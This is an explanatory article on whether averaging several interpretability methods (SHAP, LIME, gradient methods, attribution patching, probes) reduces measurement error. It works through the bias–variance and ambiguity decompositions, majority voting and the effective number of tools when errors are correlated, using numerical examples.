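# Combining several attribution or probing methods to reduce measurement error in interpretability

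## What interpretability tools measure and how they err

Interpretability researchers study how trained machine-learning models produce their outputs. A neural network holds millions or billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, so researchers examine it with tools, which here means any methods that measure a model's internals or behaviour. For example, a lender may want to know which entries on an application led a model to refuse a loan, and a safety researcher may want to know which parts of a language model produce a certain kind of answer. The available tools are imperfect, and two of them often give different readings of the same model. Scientists in other fields often combine readings from several imperfect instruments, and some interpretability researchers have begun to do the same. Whether combining readings helps depends on how the tools err, which depends on how they work.

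### How the main tools work

Many tools return an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each input feature, internal component, connection between components (an "edge") or training example contributed to an output. For input features, the model is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, such as a score for the class "high risk", and the attribution is a list with one number per feature.

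One group of methods uses gradients. Saliency, the simplest, computes how fast the output changes when each feature changes a little. Saliency maps tend to look grainy, and SmoothGrad reduces the grain by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. Integrated Gradients requires a baseline, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between that feature's input and baseline values, so that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Grad-CAM, used mostly on image networks, weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients and adds them up to produce a coarse heatmap, which the software enlarges to the size of the image.

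Perturbation methods need no access to the model's interior. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the features as players, adds them to the input one at a time, measures how much the output changes with each addition, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. With *d* features there are 2^*d* possible subsets, so most implementations, such as KernelSHAP, use a random sample.

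Activation patching is the usual reference method for a model's internal components. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, then copies one component's activation from one run into the other and measures how much the model's preference for the right answer shifts. Each component needs its own run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching instead estimates each shift by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough to score every component on a pair of prompts, as *AtP* (2024) explains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, much as Integrated Gradients does. Researchers use these scores for circuit localization, the search for the subnetwork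 responsible for a given task.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. To train a linear probe, the researcher collects one layer's activations *a* on labelled examples and fits weights *w* and a constant *b*. The probe then classifies a new example by the sign of the weighted sum *w·a* + *b*.

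### Noise, bias and mismatch

Error needs something to be measured against. Let *t* be the ground truth, the correct value of whatever the user wants to know about one case, and let *r* be the tool's reading. The error is *r* − *t*. Two further quantities help to take it apart: *a*, the average reading if the user could repeat the measurement endlessly, and *q*, the exact value of the quantity that the tool is by definition estimating. Then

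*r* − *t* = (*r* − *a*) + (*a* − *q*) + (*q* − *t*).

The first bracket is random noise, the second is the bias of the method, and the third is a mismatch between what the tool computes and what the user wants to know. The mean squared error over repeated measurements equals the variance of *r* plus (*a* − *t*)². Averaging repeated runs of one tool reduces the variance but not (*a* − *t*)². A mismatch is therefore also a bias from the user's point of view, because it remains when the measurement is repeated. A better approximation can remove the bias of a method, but fixing a mismatch requires a different tool or a different question.

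Random sampling adds noise to SHAP estimates. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compares two procedures for estimating the exact Shapley values of columns in a database. They often ranked the columns identically, especially the top ones, but differed on several tasks. Because both procedures estimate the same values, these differences come from estimation error, probably mostly from random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measures the variation more directly by running SHAP five times on each case, and treats some variation between runs as inevitable. In circuit localization, the choice of prompts also adds noise. A new sample of prompts from the same distribution may yield a different circuit, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls resampling variance.

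Attribution patching is biased because it treats the model's response to a patch as linear, when the response is often curved. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) define the error as the true patching effect minus the estimate. Its leading term is ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *δ* is the change in the activation and *H* measures how the slope of the output changes. They trace most of the error to curvature in the layers downstream of the patched component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted estimates for edges against exact patching effects and found a weak relation (R² = 0.27) with a slope of 0.531. On the whole, the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

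Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that averaging over more prompts does not remove the method's errors, because it tends to misjudge a given component in a similar way across prompts of the same task. They measured the exact effects on a small set of calibration prompts, calculated each component's mean error there, and added it to the averages for new prompts. On a factual-completion task, this correction removed 75% to 79% of the error in those averages, which would not have been possible if the errors were pure noise.

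As an example of mismatch, suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone, and postcode correlates with income in the data. Interventional (or marginal) SHAP fills in an absent feature with values from a reference set, regardless of the other features. It gives postcode a score of zero because changing the postcode never changes the output. Conditional SHAP fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones, and gives postcode some credit because it helps predict income. Both scores may be exact, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcode will get a wrong answer from the conditional version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which they rarely are in real data.

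Methods also diverge in a similar way when they handle interactions between features differently, which is the other main source of divergence that *GRANITE* (2026) discusses. Suppose a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and an absent feature counts as 0. Removing either feature drops the output from 1 to 0, so a method that scores features by removal gives each a 1. SHAP gives each 0.5 because it averages over the orders in which the features can be added, and the first adds 0 while the second adds 1. Neither method has miscalculated. A researcher who treats a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses a property may also be measuring the wrong thing, because a probe can read a property from the activations accurately even if the model never uses it.

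All of this requires a correct answer to compare with, and interpretability seldom has one. Attribution patching is an exception because exact patching can check it, though this takes more compute. The check covers only the effect of patching one component at a time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit when many components change together. For input features, researchers sometimes build artificial datasets in which they know which features matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses such a benchmark but cautions that when the model gets a case wrong, a high score on a meaningless feature may be correct, because the known answer describes the data and the model may have learned to rely on something else. When there is no known answer, most researchers use faithfulness metrics, which score how well an attribution predicts what happens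 when parts of the input or model change.

### How far the tools disagree

The standard study of disagreement is by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, who began by interviewing 25 data scientists in American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two said that they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often met some form of disagreement between them. Nearly all of them, 24, regarded the raw scores of different methods as not comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are in different units. What they compared were the top features, their order and their signs. (The difference in units also matters for anyone who wants to average: the scores first need a common scale.)

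Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two methods have in common, while rank agreement counts a feature only if it is also in the same position in both lists. If one method ranks income, age and debt in that order, and another ranks age, income and debt, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is one third. The team applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) to models for two tabular datasets (criminal defendants and loan applicants), one dataset of news texts and one of images.

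Agreement varied with the data and the pair of methods. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order (a negative rank correlation) on multiple cases. On news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored larger patches of the picture, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Some pairs agreed reliably on the tabular data, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, as expected, since SmoothGrad is an average of gradients.

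Noise probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Bias and mismatch are likelier causes. In a follow-up study, about two dozen practitioners and researchers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses on how they resolve such conflicts, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

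More recent measurements suggest that the problem persists and extends beyond input features. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods that score training documents for their influence on a language model's output. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and compared the methods on 1,000 documents per model-dataset combination. The rankings from gradient-based and embedding-based methods had a negligible correlation with each other.

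They also ran an easier test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only pairings of word-overlap with embedding methods exceeded 0.65. The broad pattern held across models and tasks, so it is unlikely to come from one particular set-up.

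Circuits can be just as unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing how one method aggregates its scores and patches its activations produced a circuit with little overlap with the median circuit for the same task. Only 8.6% of the edges found in either circuit appeared in both. On regression tasks, however, most of the methods in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* ranked database columns similarly. Disagreement seems to depend heavily on the task, the family of methods and the unit being scored, and no single figure describes the field.

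### What disagreement proves

If two tools give different values for the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong. The sizes of their errors must add up to at least the difference between the values, so at least one tool is off by half that difference or more. The difference doesn't show which tool that is, because subtracting one value from the other cancels the true value. The subtraction also cancels any error the tools share.

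Suppose two tools estimate a component's effect at 0.5 and 0.7. If the true effect is 0.6, both are off by 0.1 in opposite directions and their average is exact. If it is 0.5, the first tool is exact and averaging introduces an error of 0.1. If it is 0.2, both estimates are too high, and the average is further off than the first tool's estimate. The user sees the same two numbers in all three cases. This is why *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), summarising Krishna and colleagues, says practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, "if any".

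Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two attributions is correct, because each method makes its own assumptions about what an absent feature means or what the input should be compared with, so choosing a method means choosing assumptions. Their objection holds for someone who has no particular question in mind. The auditor with the postcode has a question that fixes *t*, so one of the two SHAP scores is wrong for her purpose, even if it is an exact answer to a different question. The objection still matters when tools are combined, because an average of exact answers to two different questions may answer neither.

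### Average them or use the best one

A user with several imperfect tools can average their readings or use only the best one. Averaging should be compared with the best single tool, the one with the smallest error on the quantity of interest. Beating the tools' average error is easier, but that is a modest achievement if one tool was much better than the others. However, the user often does not know which tool is best, since finding out requires ground truth that is usually missing. The value of averaging also depends heavily on whether the tools err in the same direction on the same cases.

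In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, complained in a memo that almost every paper in the field studies one technique at a time, and he called for more research on how tools work together. He pointed to image recognition and reinforcement learning, where combining existing techniques had produced large gains. The combinations he had in mind included training a model to be easier to analyse and then applying a second tool to it. Averaging several readings of one quantity is a narrower proposal and easier to test. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) studies the standard form of averaging, which merges several attributions of the same model prediction into one weighted average.

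Combining attributions from several models is different from ensembling their predictions, although both can involve averaging. An ensemble averages predictions to get closer to the correct label, which is the same for every model, whereas the correct attribution can differ between models because they may reach the same prediction in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates this effect by applying SHAP to different models that make the same predictions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps correlated only moderately between network architectures, and much less than within one architecture. Some of that variation may be measurement error, but some is probably a real difference between the networks, and averaging over it would produce a description that doesn't fit any particular model.

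## Why an average beats the typical tool but not always the best one

When several tools measure the same quantity, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average of their squared errors. This follows from algebra alone, however good the tools are and whatever causes their errors. The best single tool may still be more accurate than the average.

### The ambiguity decomposition

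Suppose *m* tools give the readings *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ of a quantity whose true value is *t*, and let *r̄* be the average reading. The error of tool *i* splits into its distance from the average and the average's own error:

*r*ᵢ − *t* = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) + (*r̄* − *t*).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)² + (*r̄* − *t*)² + 2(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)(*r̄* − *t*). The next step is to take the mean over all the tools. The middle term is the same for every tool, so it stays as it is. The last term disappears because the deviations *r*ᵢ − *r̄* add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

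(*r̄* − *t*)² = mean of (*r*ᵢ − *t*)² − mean of (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)².

The squared error of the average therefore equals the mean squared error of the tools minus their spread around the average. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the spread the "ambiguity", so the result is usually called the ambiguity decomposition. The spread cannot be negative, and it is zero only when all the readings are identical. Because the equation holds for each case, it also holds for errors averaged over many cases.

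Calculating the spread does not require the true value, so a user can work out exactly how much the average improves on the typical tool without knowing the error of either.

The proof also works for unequal weights *w*ᵢ if *r̄* becomes the weighted average and both means on the right use the same weights. The weights must sum to one so that the deviations cancel, and none can be negative, or the spread could be negative too. The error of the weighted average is then guaranteed to be no larger than the weighted mean of the tools' errors. If a poor tool gets most of the weight, its error dominates that mean, and the guarantee is weak.

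### When the average beats the best tool

Suppose the true value is 10 and three tools read 9, 13 and 14. Their squared errors are 1, 9 and 16, with a mean of 8.67. The average reading is 12, and the mean squared distance of the readings from it is 4.67, so the squared error of the average is 8.67 − 4.67 = 4. This is less than half the tools' mean squared error but four times the squared error of the best tool.

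Now suppose the tools read 9, 12 and 9. The squared errors are 1, 4 and 1, with a mean of 2, and the spread is also 2. The average equals the true value, 10, so it beats every tool.

By the decomposition, the average beats the best tool exactly when the spread is larger than the gap between the mean squared error and the best tool's squared error. The average loses to the best tool in the first example, where the gap is 7.67 and the spread is 4.67, and beats it in the second, where the gap is 1 and the spread is 2. The user can calculate the spread but needs the true value to calculate the gap.

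For a single reading, an average can beat the best tool only if the tools' errors fall on both sides of the truth. If every tool reads too high, the lowest reading is the best one, and no average can be lower than that. The errors also have to be of similar size, as the first example shows. With two tools that err in opposite directions, the plain average beats the better tool only if the worse tool's error is less than three times the better tool's error.

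Over many cases, an average can also beat the best tool when the tools are wrong on different cases. Suppose one tool is exact on the first case and 2 too high on the second, and another tool does the reverse. Each has a mean squared error of 2. Their average is 1 too high on both cases, so its mean squared error is 1, even though neither tool was ever too low. The same applies to the pixels of a heatmap, where one method may be accurate on the edges of an object and another on its interior. If one tool is better everywhere and all the tools err in the same direction, averaging can only make the best tool's readings worse.

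The decomposition guarantees that the average's squared error is no larger than the mean squared error of the tools, but the average can still be less accurate than the best tool, as the readings 9, 13 and 14 show. This guarantee is useful to someone who cannot tell the tools apart. A user who picks one of *m* tools at random has an expected squared error equal to that mean, so the average does at least as well as a random choice, as Mattei and Garreau (2023) point out in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*. Many of the practitioners whom Krishna and colleagues surveyed resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, and an average would probably serve them better. Someone with good evidence that one tool is much more accurate than the others has no assurance that the average will do as well as that tool.

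Unequal weights can improve on the plain average, but only if the user has some idea of which tools should get more weight. If the tool that reads 9 gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, the combined reading is 10.8 and its squared error is 0.64, which is smaller than the best tool's squared error of 1. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the combined reading is 12.6 and its squared error is 6.76, which is larger than the plain average's.

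### The decomposition in interpretability

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, applied the decomposition to image heatmaps. They assumed that every image has a "true" explanation, also a heatmap, and defined a method's error as the squared distance between its heatmap and the true one. The rest of the proof is the same as above, with heatmaps in place of single numbers. They scaled each heatmap so that its scores add up to one, and weighted all the methods equally because they assumed the methods were equally good.

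The algebra works for any target, whether or not it is a true explanation. If *t* is 100, the readings 9, 13 and 14 have a mean squared error of about 7,748.7, and their average has one of 7,744. The difference is again 4.67. Likewise, the average of several heatmaps is at least as close to a picture of random noise as the typical heatmap is. The theorem is therefore no evidence that a true explanation exists or that the average is near it. It also doesn't establish which question the true explanation answers.

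Rieger and Hansen claim to have proved only how the average compares with the "typical" method. They base their claim that averaging outperforms any single method on experiments. In a test on one network, they also found that averaging two methods always improved on the mean of the two methods' scores, and they took this as confirmation of the theorem. However, the test measured how fast the model's output changed as they replaced the most relevant parts of the image, while the theorem is about squared distance to a true explanation. The result is therefore separate evidence in favour of averaging. The theorem also doesn't cover their second way of combining heatmaps, which divides the average by the disagreement at each pixel.

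Decker and colleagues compare attributions with quantities that researchers can measure, rather than with the true explanation. Their Theorem 4.2 applies to what they call generalized L2 metrics, for which lower values are better. Each metric computes one or more weighted sums of the attribution's scores, compares the result with a target, and averages the squared difference over many random trials.

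Infidelity, a common faithfulness metric, fits this description. In each trial the researcher replaces a random region of the image, for example with a blurred version, and records how much the model's output falls. The attribution's scores for that region should add up to that fall. If the output falls by 10 and three attributions give the region total scores of 9, 13 and 14, the calculation is the same as in the first example. By the theorem, the infidelity of a weighted average of attributions equals the weighted mean of their infidelities minus a spread term, as long as the weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

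This version needs no hypothetical truth, but it shows an improvement only on the chosen metric. The proof also uses one target for all the tools, and some metrics the paper lists don't meet this condition. For Average-Sensitivity, which measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, each tool's target is its own attribution for the altered input. A similar proof works if the weights are the same for both inputs. The gain then depends on how differently the tools' scores *change*, which may have little to do with how far apart the scores are.

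The title of their paper refers to "provably better" explanations, and in Theorem 4.2 this means better than the weighted mean of the tools' results. They also argue that if the weights minimise the metric exactly, the combination cannot score worse than the best tool, because one option is to give that tool all the weight. A plain average has no such guarantee, and in their robustness tests it did worse than the best single method on four of five image models.

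### Why disagreement is not a good sign in itself

The decomposition subtracts the spread, so more disagreement between tools makes their average more accurate if the individual errors do not grow. Krogh and Vedelsby attached this condition when they wrote "We want the networks to disagree!" It is hard to meet because the squared error of the average cannot be negative, which means the mean squared error of the tools is always at least as large as their spread. If the tools disagree widely, the typical tool must therefore be inaccurate.

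Adding a bad fourth tool to the three that read 9, 13 and 14 can make the average worse or better. If the fourth tool reads 22, the mean squared error of the tools rises from 8.67 to 42.5 and the spread from 4.67 to 22.25. The average becomes 14.5, and its squared error grows from 4 to 20.25. If the fourth tool reads 2 instead, the spread is again 22.25, but the mean squared error rises only to 22.5. The average becomes 9.5, with a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than that of any of the four tools. The average improves because the new tool's error happens to offset the errors of the tools that read too high. The spread is the same in both cases, so the user can't tell from it whether the new tool helped.

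Low disagreement doesn't prove that the tools are accurate, either. If three tools all read 15 and each has a squared error of 25, their spread is zero, but their average also has a squared error of 25.

Experiments with neural networks show the same trade-off. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to approximate a simple function and withheld a different part of the data from each, which should make them disagree more but also leaves each with less to learn from. Withholding 40 of the 200 examples gave about the same combined error as withholding none, and in other set-ups the error could rise or fall. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), Wood, Mu and colleagues compared groups of small networks with groups of larger ones that classified handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones had a lower combined error because each was more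 accurate. They conclude that more disagreement lowers the error only if the bias and variance of the individual models stay the same.

Mattei and Garreau prove that removing a tool at random makes the average worse in expectation, or at least no better, under the same kinds of loss for which averaging is safe. With the readings 9, 13 and 14, random removal raises the expected squared error from 4 to 5.17. But removing the tool that reads 14 lowers it to 1, so a user who can identify the worst tool may do better without it.

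### Why the loss must be convex

So far the penalty for an error, or the "loss", has been its square. The comparison with the typical tool also holds for any other convex loss, such as absolute error. A loss is convex if its value at a point between two readings is never higher than the matching weighted average of its values at the two readings. Mattei and Garreau summarise the classical result that, under a convex loss, the average's loss is no higher than the mean of the individual tools' losses, and therefore no higher than the worst tool's. Like the result for squared error, this doesn't guarantee that the average does as well as the best tool.

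The apparent gain from averaging depends on the choice of loss. Under absolute error, averaging gains nothing when all the errors are on the same side. For example, the readings 13 and 14 have a mean error of 3.5, and their average is also off by 3.5. Under squared error, averaging them reduces the error slightly, from 12.5 to 12.25, because squaring penalises the larger error more heavily.

If a loss curves the other way, the inequality reverses. Decker and colleagues include one such metric, which tests whether an attribution changes when the researcher scrambles the model's parameters. An attribution that stays the same probably carries little information about the model. Larger changes are better, so they put a minus sign in front of the squared change. Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply to this metric because it covers generalized L2 metrics, which are averages of squares and can't be negative.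 A fixed weighted average of attributions changes no more than the individual attributions typically do, so it scores no better than the typical tool, and usually worse.

The most common non-convex loss counts each answer as either right or wrong. Suppose three probes classify five statements as true or false, and a majority vote decides each answer.

| Statement | Correct answer | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C | Majority |
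|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | false | false |
| 5 | true | false | false | true | false |

Each probe is right on three statements, but the majority is right on only two, so it does worse than the average probe and, here, worse than every individual probe. All the probes are right on two statements, where the extra correct votes add nothing. On each of the other three, only one probe is right and the others outvote it. Majority voting is still a form of averaging, since it counts "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 and rounds the mean, but the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway point, so a small shift in the mean can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

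If the correct answer to statements 3, 4 and 5 were "false", the same votes, with the same disagreements, would make each probe right on four statements and the majority right on all five. Wood and colleagues prove that whenever answers are simply right or wrong, the gain or loss from combining them depends on the correct answers, whatever rule combines them. Unlike with squared error, the user therefore can't calculate it from the votes alone.

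Mattei and Garreau show the difference between the two kinds of loss using photographs of skin lesions. They trained one network to distinguish melanomas from benign lesions and made many predictions for each image by randomly switching off parts of the network each time. As they averaged more predictions, accuracy rose on the images that the average of very many predictions would classify correctly and fell on the rest, with no clear trend overall. Cross-entropy, a convex loss that penalises a low probability for the correct answer, fell for both sets of images.

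For probes that give probabilities, it may therefore be safer to average the probabilities and judge the result by cross-entropy. Wood and colleagues show that a plain average then does at least as well as the typical model, although the size of the gain depends on the correct answer. For example, if two probes give a statement probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97 of being true, their plain average is 0.835. Its cross-entropy is lower than the typical probe's by 0.01 if the statement is true and by 0.55 if it is false. A normalised geometric mean, which averages the probabilities on a logarithmic scale, gives about 0.90 and a gain of 0.08 in both cases.

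The same difficulty arises with attributions when the user only wants to know which feature matters most. Suppose the correct answer is income. Two tools give income a score of 0.45, age 0.40 and debt 0.15, while a third gives age 0.80 and the others 0.10 each. Two of the three tools are right, but the averaged scores are 0.53 for age and 0.33 for income, so the average picks the wrong feature. The averaged scores may still be closer to the true ones in squared distance than the typical tool's scores are, but the decomposition covers only squared distance, not the choice of the top feature.

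## How correlated errors limit the gain

Averaging works best when the methods are wrong on different cases. Error correlation measures how much their errors coincide. Even a moderate correlation severely limits the gain, so a third or fourth method may add very little.

### Correlated errors and correlated readings

Suppose two tools measure the same quantity on many cases, such as the effects of several hundred components of a model. Let *e*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *t* be tool *i*'s error on a case, *b*ᵢ its mean error over all the cases and *s*ᵢ the standard deviation of its errors. The covariance of the two tools' errors is the mean of (*e*₁ − *b*₁)(*e*₂ − *b*₂), and their error correlation is

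*ρ* = covariance / (*s*₁*s*₂).

The correlation between two tools' errors runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that when one tool's error (its reading minus the true value) is above its average, the other's tends to be too. A value of zero means that one tool's error on a case does not linearly predict the other's.

The correlation between two tools' errors is different from the correlation between their readings. Two accurate tools will agree closely because both measure the same true effects. For example, suppose the true effects have a variance of 9 across components, and each tool adds an error with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to the true effect and to the other tool's error. Each tool's readings then have a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from the true effects, so the readings correlate at 0.9 although the errors are uncorrelated. If the errors correlated at 0.5, the readings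 would correlate at 0.95. A user who sees only the readings could hardly distinguish the two cases, and estimating the error correlation without true values takes extra assumptions.

Studies of human experts often report how strongly the experts' opinions correlate. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models where such correlations come from. In one example, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, and the average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60. That correlation could arise because they made the same mistakes or because they all had a fair idea of the sales.

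### Bias, variance and covariance

The formula for *ρ* subtracts each tool's mean error, so a constant error does not affect *ρ*. If two tools both read 2 too high on average and otherwise err independently, their error correlation is zero, but their average still reads 2 too high. A full account of averaging must therefore include bias as well as correlation.

Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived such an account for averages of several estimators. Their expression has terms for bias, variance, covariance and noise variance. The last of these covers random error in the target values, and it drops out if *t* is exact. The rest is quick to derive. The error of a plain average of *m* tools is the mean of their errors, and its mean square equals the square of its own mean plus its variance. Its mean is *b̄*, the average of the tools' biases. Its variance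 is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, divided by *m*². With *v̄* for the average variance and *c̄* for the average covariance between two tools, this gives

mean squared error of the average = *b̄*² + *v̄*/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)*c̄*.

Adding tools shrinks the variance term towards zero, while the covariance term grows towards *c̄*. The bias term doesn't depend on *m*. If ten tools all read 2 too high on average, the mean squared error of their average can't fall below 4. Unequal weights don't help, because any weights that sum to one leave a common bias of 2 unchanged. Biases that differ between tools can cancel, as 3, −2 and −1 would.

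So far, bias has meant the error that remains when the user measures the same case again. This error often varies between cases. Attribution patching, for example, misjudges a component more when the model's response to it is strongly curved. In the decomposition, *b*ᵢ is only the part of the bias common to all cases. The part that varies counts towards the variance and, if another tool has similar errors on the same cases, towards the covariance. If two tools misjudge components in similar ways when the response is strongly curved, their errors would therefore be correlated even if neither tool reads too high or too low on average.

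### The effective number of tools

The decomposition becomes simpler if all the tools are unbiased, have the same error variance *s*², and have the same error correlation *ρ* with one another. Then *v̄* is *s*² and *c̄* is *ρs*², so

variance of the average = *s*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*).

Adding more tools reduces only the second part. The variance stays above *ρs*² no matter how many tools there are, as long as *ρ* is positive and less than one.

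A set of *n* tools with independent errors would have a variance of *s*²/*n*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of tools, which is the number of independent tools that would reduce the variance by as much:

*n* = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

As the number of tools *m* grows, the equivalent number of independent tools *n* approaches 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the tools' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten tools are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of tools is equivalent to more than two. This result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). Clemen and Winkler studied sources of information with correlated estimation errors and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low".

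| Error correlation | 2 tools | 3 tools | 10 tools | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

These figures refer to variance. The standard deviation, which is closer to the typical size of an error, is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number, so two independent tools reduce it by only 29%. Negatively correlated errors would make the effective number larger than the actual number of tools. This is hard to achieve with a large set, because the correlation shared by every pair of *m* tools can't be lower than −1/(*m* − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten tools.

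The formula uses the correlation between the tools' errors. Broomell and Budescu state it for experts whose "opinions" are correlated, so a reader could easily insert the correlation between the readings instead. In the earlier example, where the readings correlate at 0.9 and the errors are independent, this mistake would make the ten tools appear equivalent to 1.1 independent tools instead of ten.

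Tools also tend to come in families, so the correlation is rarely the same for every pair. Suppose one gradient method and one perturbation method are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Their average has a variance of 0.60*s*². The user then adds two more gradient methods that are just as accurate. The errors of the three gradient methods correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.2 with those of the perturbation method. The variance of the plain average rises to 0.66*s*², because three quarters of the weight goes to one family. If the user averages the three gradient methods first and then averages the result with the perturbation method, the variance is 0.58*s*². Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, suggest the same two-stage procedure for epidemic forecasts.

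### When the average beats the better of two tools

If two unbiased tools are equally accurate, their average beats both of them unless their errors are perfectly correlated. Usually one tool is more accurate than the other. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the better tool's errors and *qs* that of the worse tool's, so that *q* is the ratio of worse to better. The variance of the plain average is

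¼(*s*² + *q*²*s*² + 2*ρqs*²).

The average beats the better tool if this is less than *s*². Multiplying by 4 and dividing by *s*² leaves 1 + *q*² + 2*ρq* < 4, or *q*² + 2*ρq* − 3 < 0. Since *q* is positive, this holds exactly when

*q* < √(*ρ*² + 3) − *ρ*.

| Error correlation | The average beats the better tool if *q* is below | Fall in standard deviation if *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.00 | 100% |
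| 0 | 1.73 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 2.5% |

If two tools have independent errors, averaging them improves on the better tool as long as the worse tool's standard deviation is no more than 73% larger. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, that limit falls to 5%. At this correlation, averaging two equally good tools reduces the standard deviation by only 2.5%, while adding a tool with twice the standard deviation of the better one makes the average's standard deviation 47% larger than the better tool's.

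A shared bias makes the condition stricter. The inequality still holds for biased tools if root mean squared errors replace the standard deviations, and *ρ* becomes the mean product of the two errors divided by both root mean squared errors. If two tools both read 2 too high on average and have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, their ordinary error correlation is zero, but the adjusted one is 0.8. At that value, the average has a lower root mean squared error than the better tool alone only if the worse tool's is less than 1.11 times the better tool's.

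These limits apply to plain averages, not to weighted ones.

### Repeated runs and different tools

Running one tool many times is the easiest way to get several readings. Suppose the part of the error that persists between runs has a variance of 3 across cases and the random part has a variance of 1. Any two runs share the persistent part, so their errors have a correlation of 3/4. Averaging more runs lowers the variance from 4 towards 3 but never below 3, which is the variance that 1.33 independent tools would give. Averaging also doesn't remove any mean error.

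The average of repeated runs therefore converges on a value that still contains the tool's bias. For the auditor with the postcode, more random samples would only bring the conditional SHAP estimate closer to the wrong answer.

The effective number of runs can rise even as their average gets worse. If the random part's variance rises from 1 to 3 while the persistent part's stays at 3, the correlation between runs falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and ten runs are equivalent to 1.82 independent ones instead of 1.29. But the variance of their average rises from 3.1 to 3.3. The runs are less correlated only because each is noisier. Similarly, in Broomell and Budescu's model of experts, less reliable judges are less correlated.

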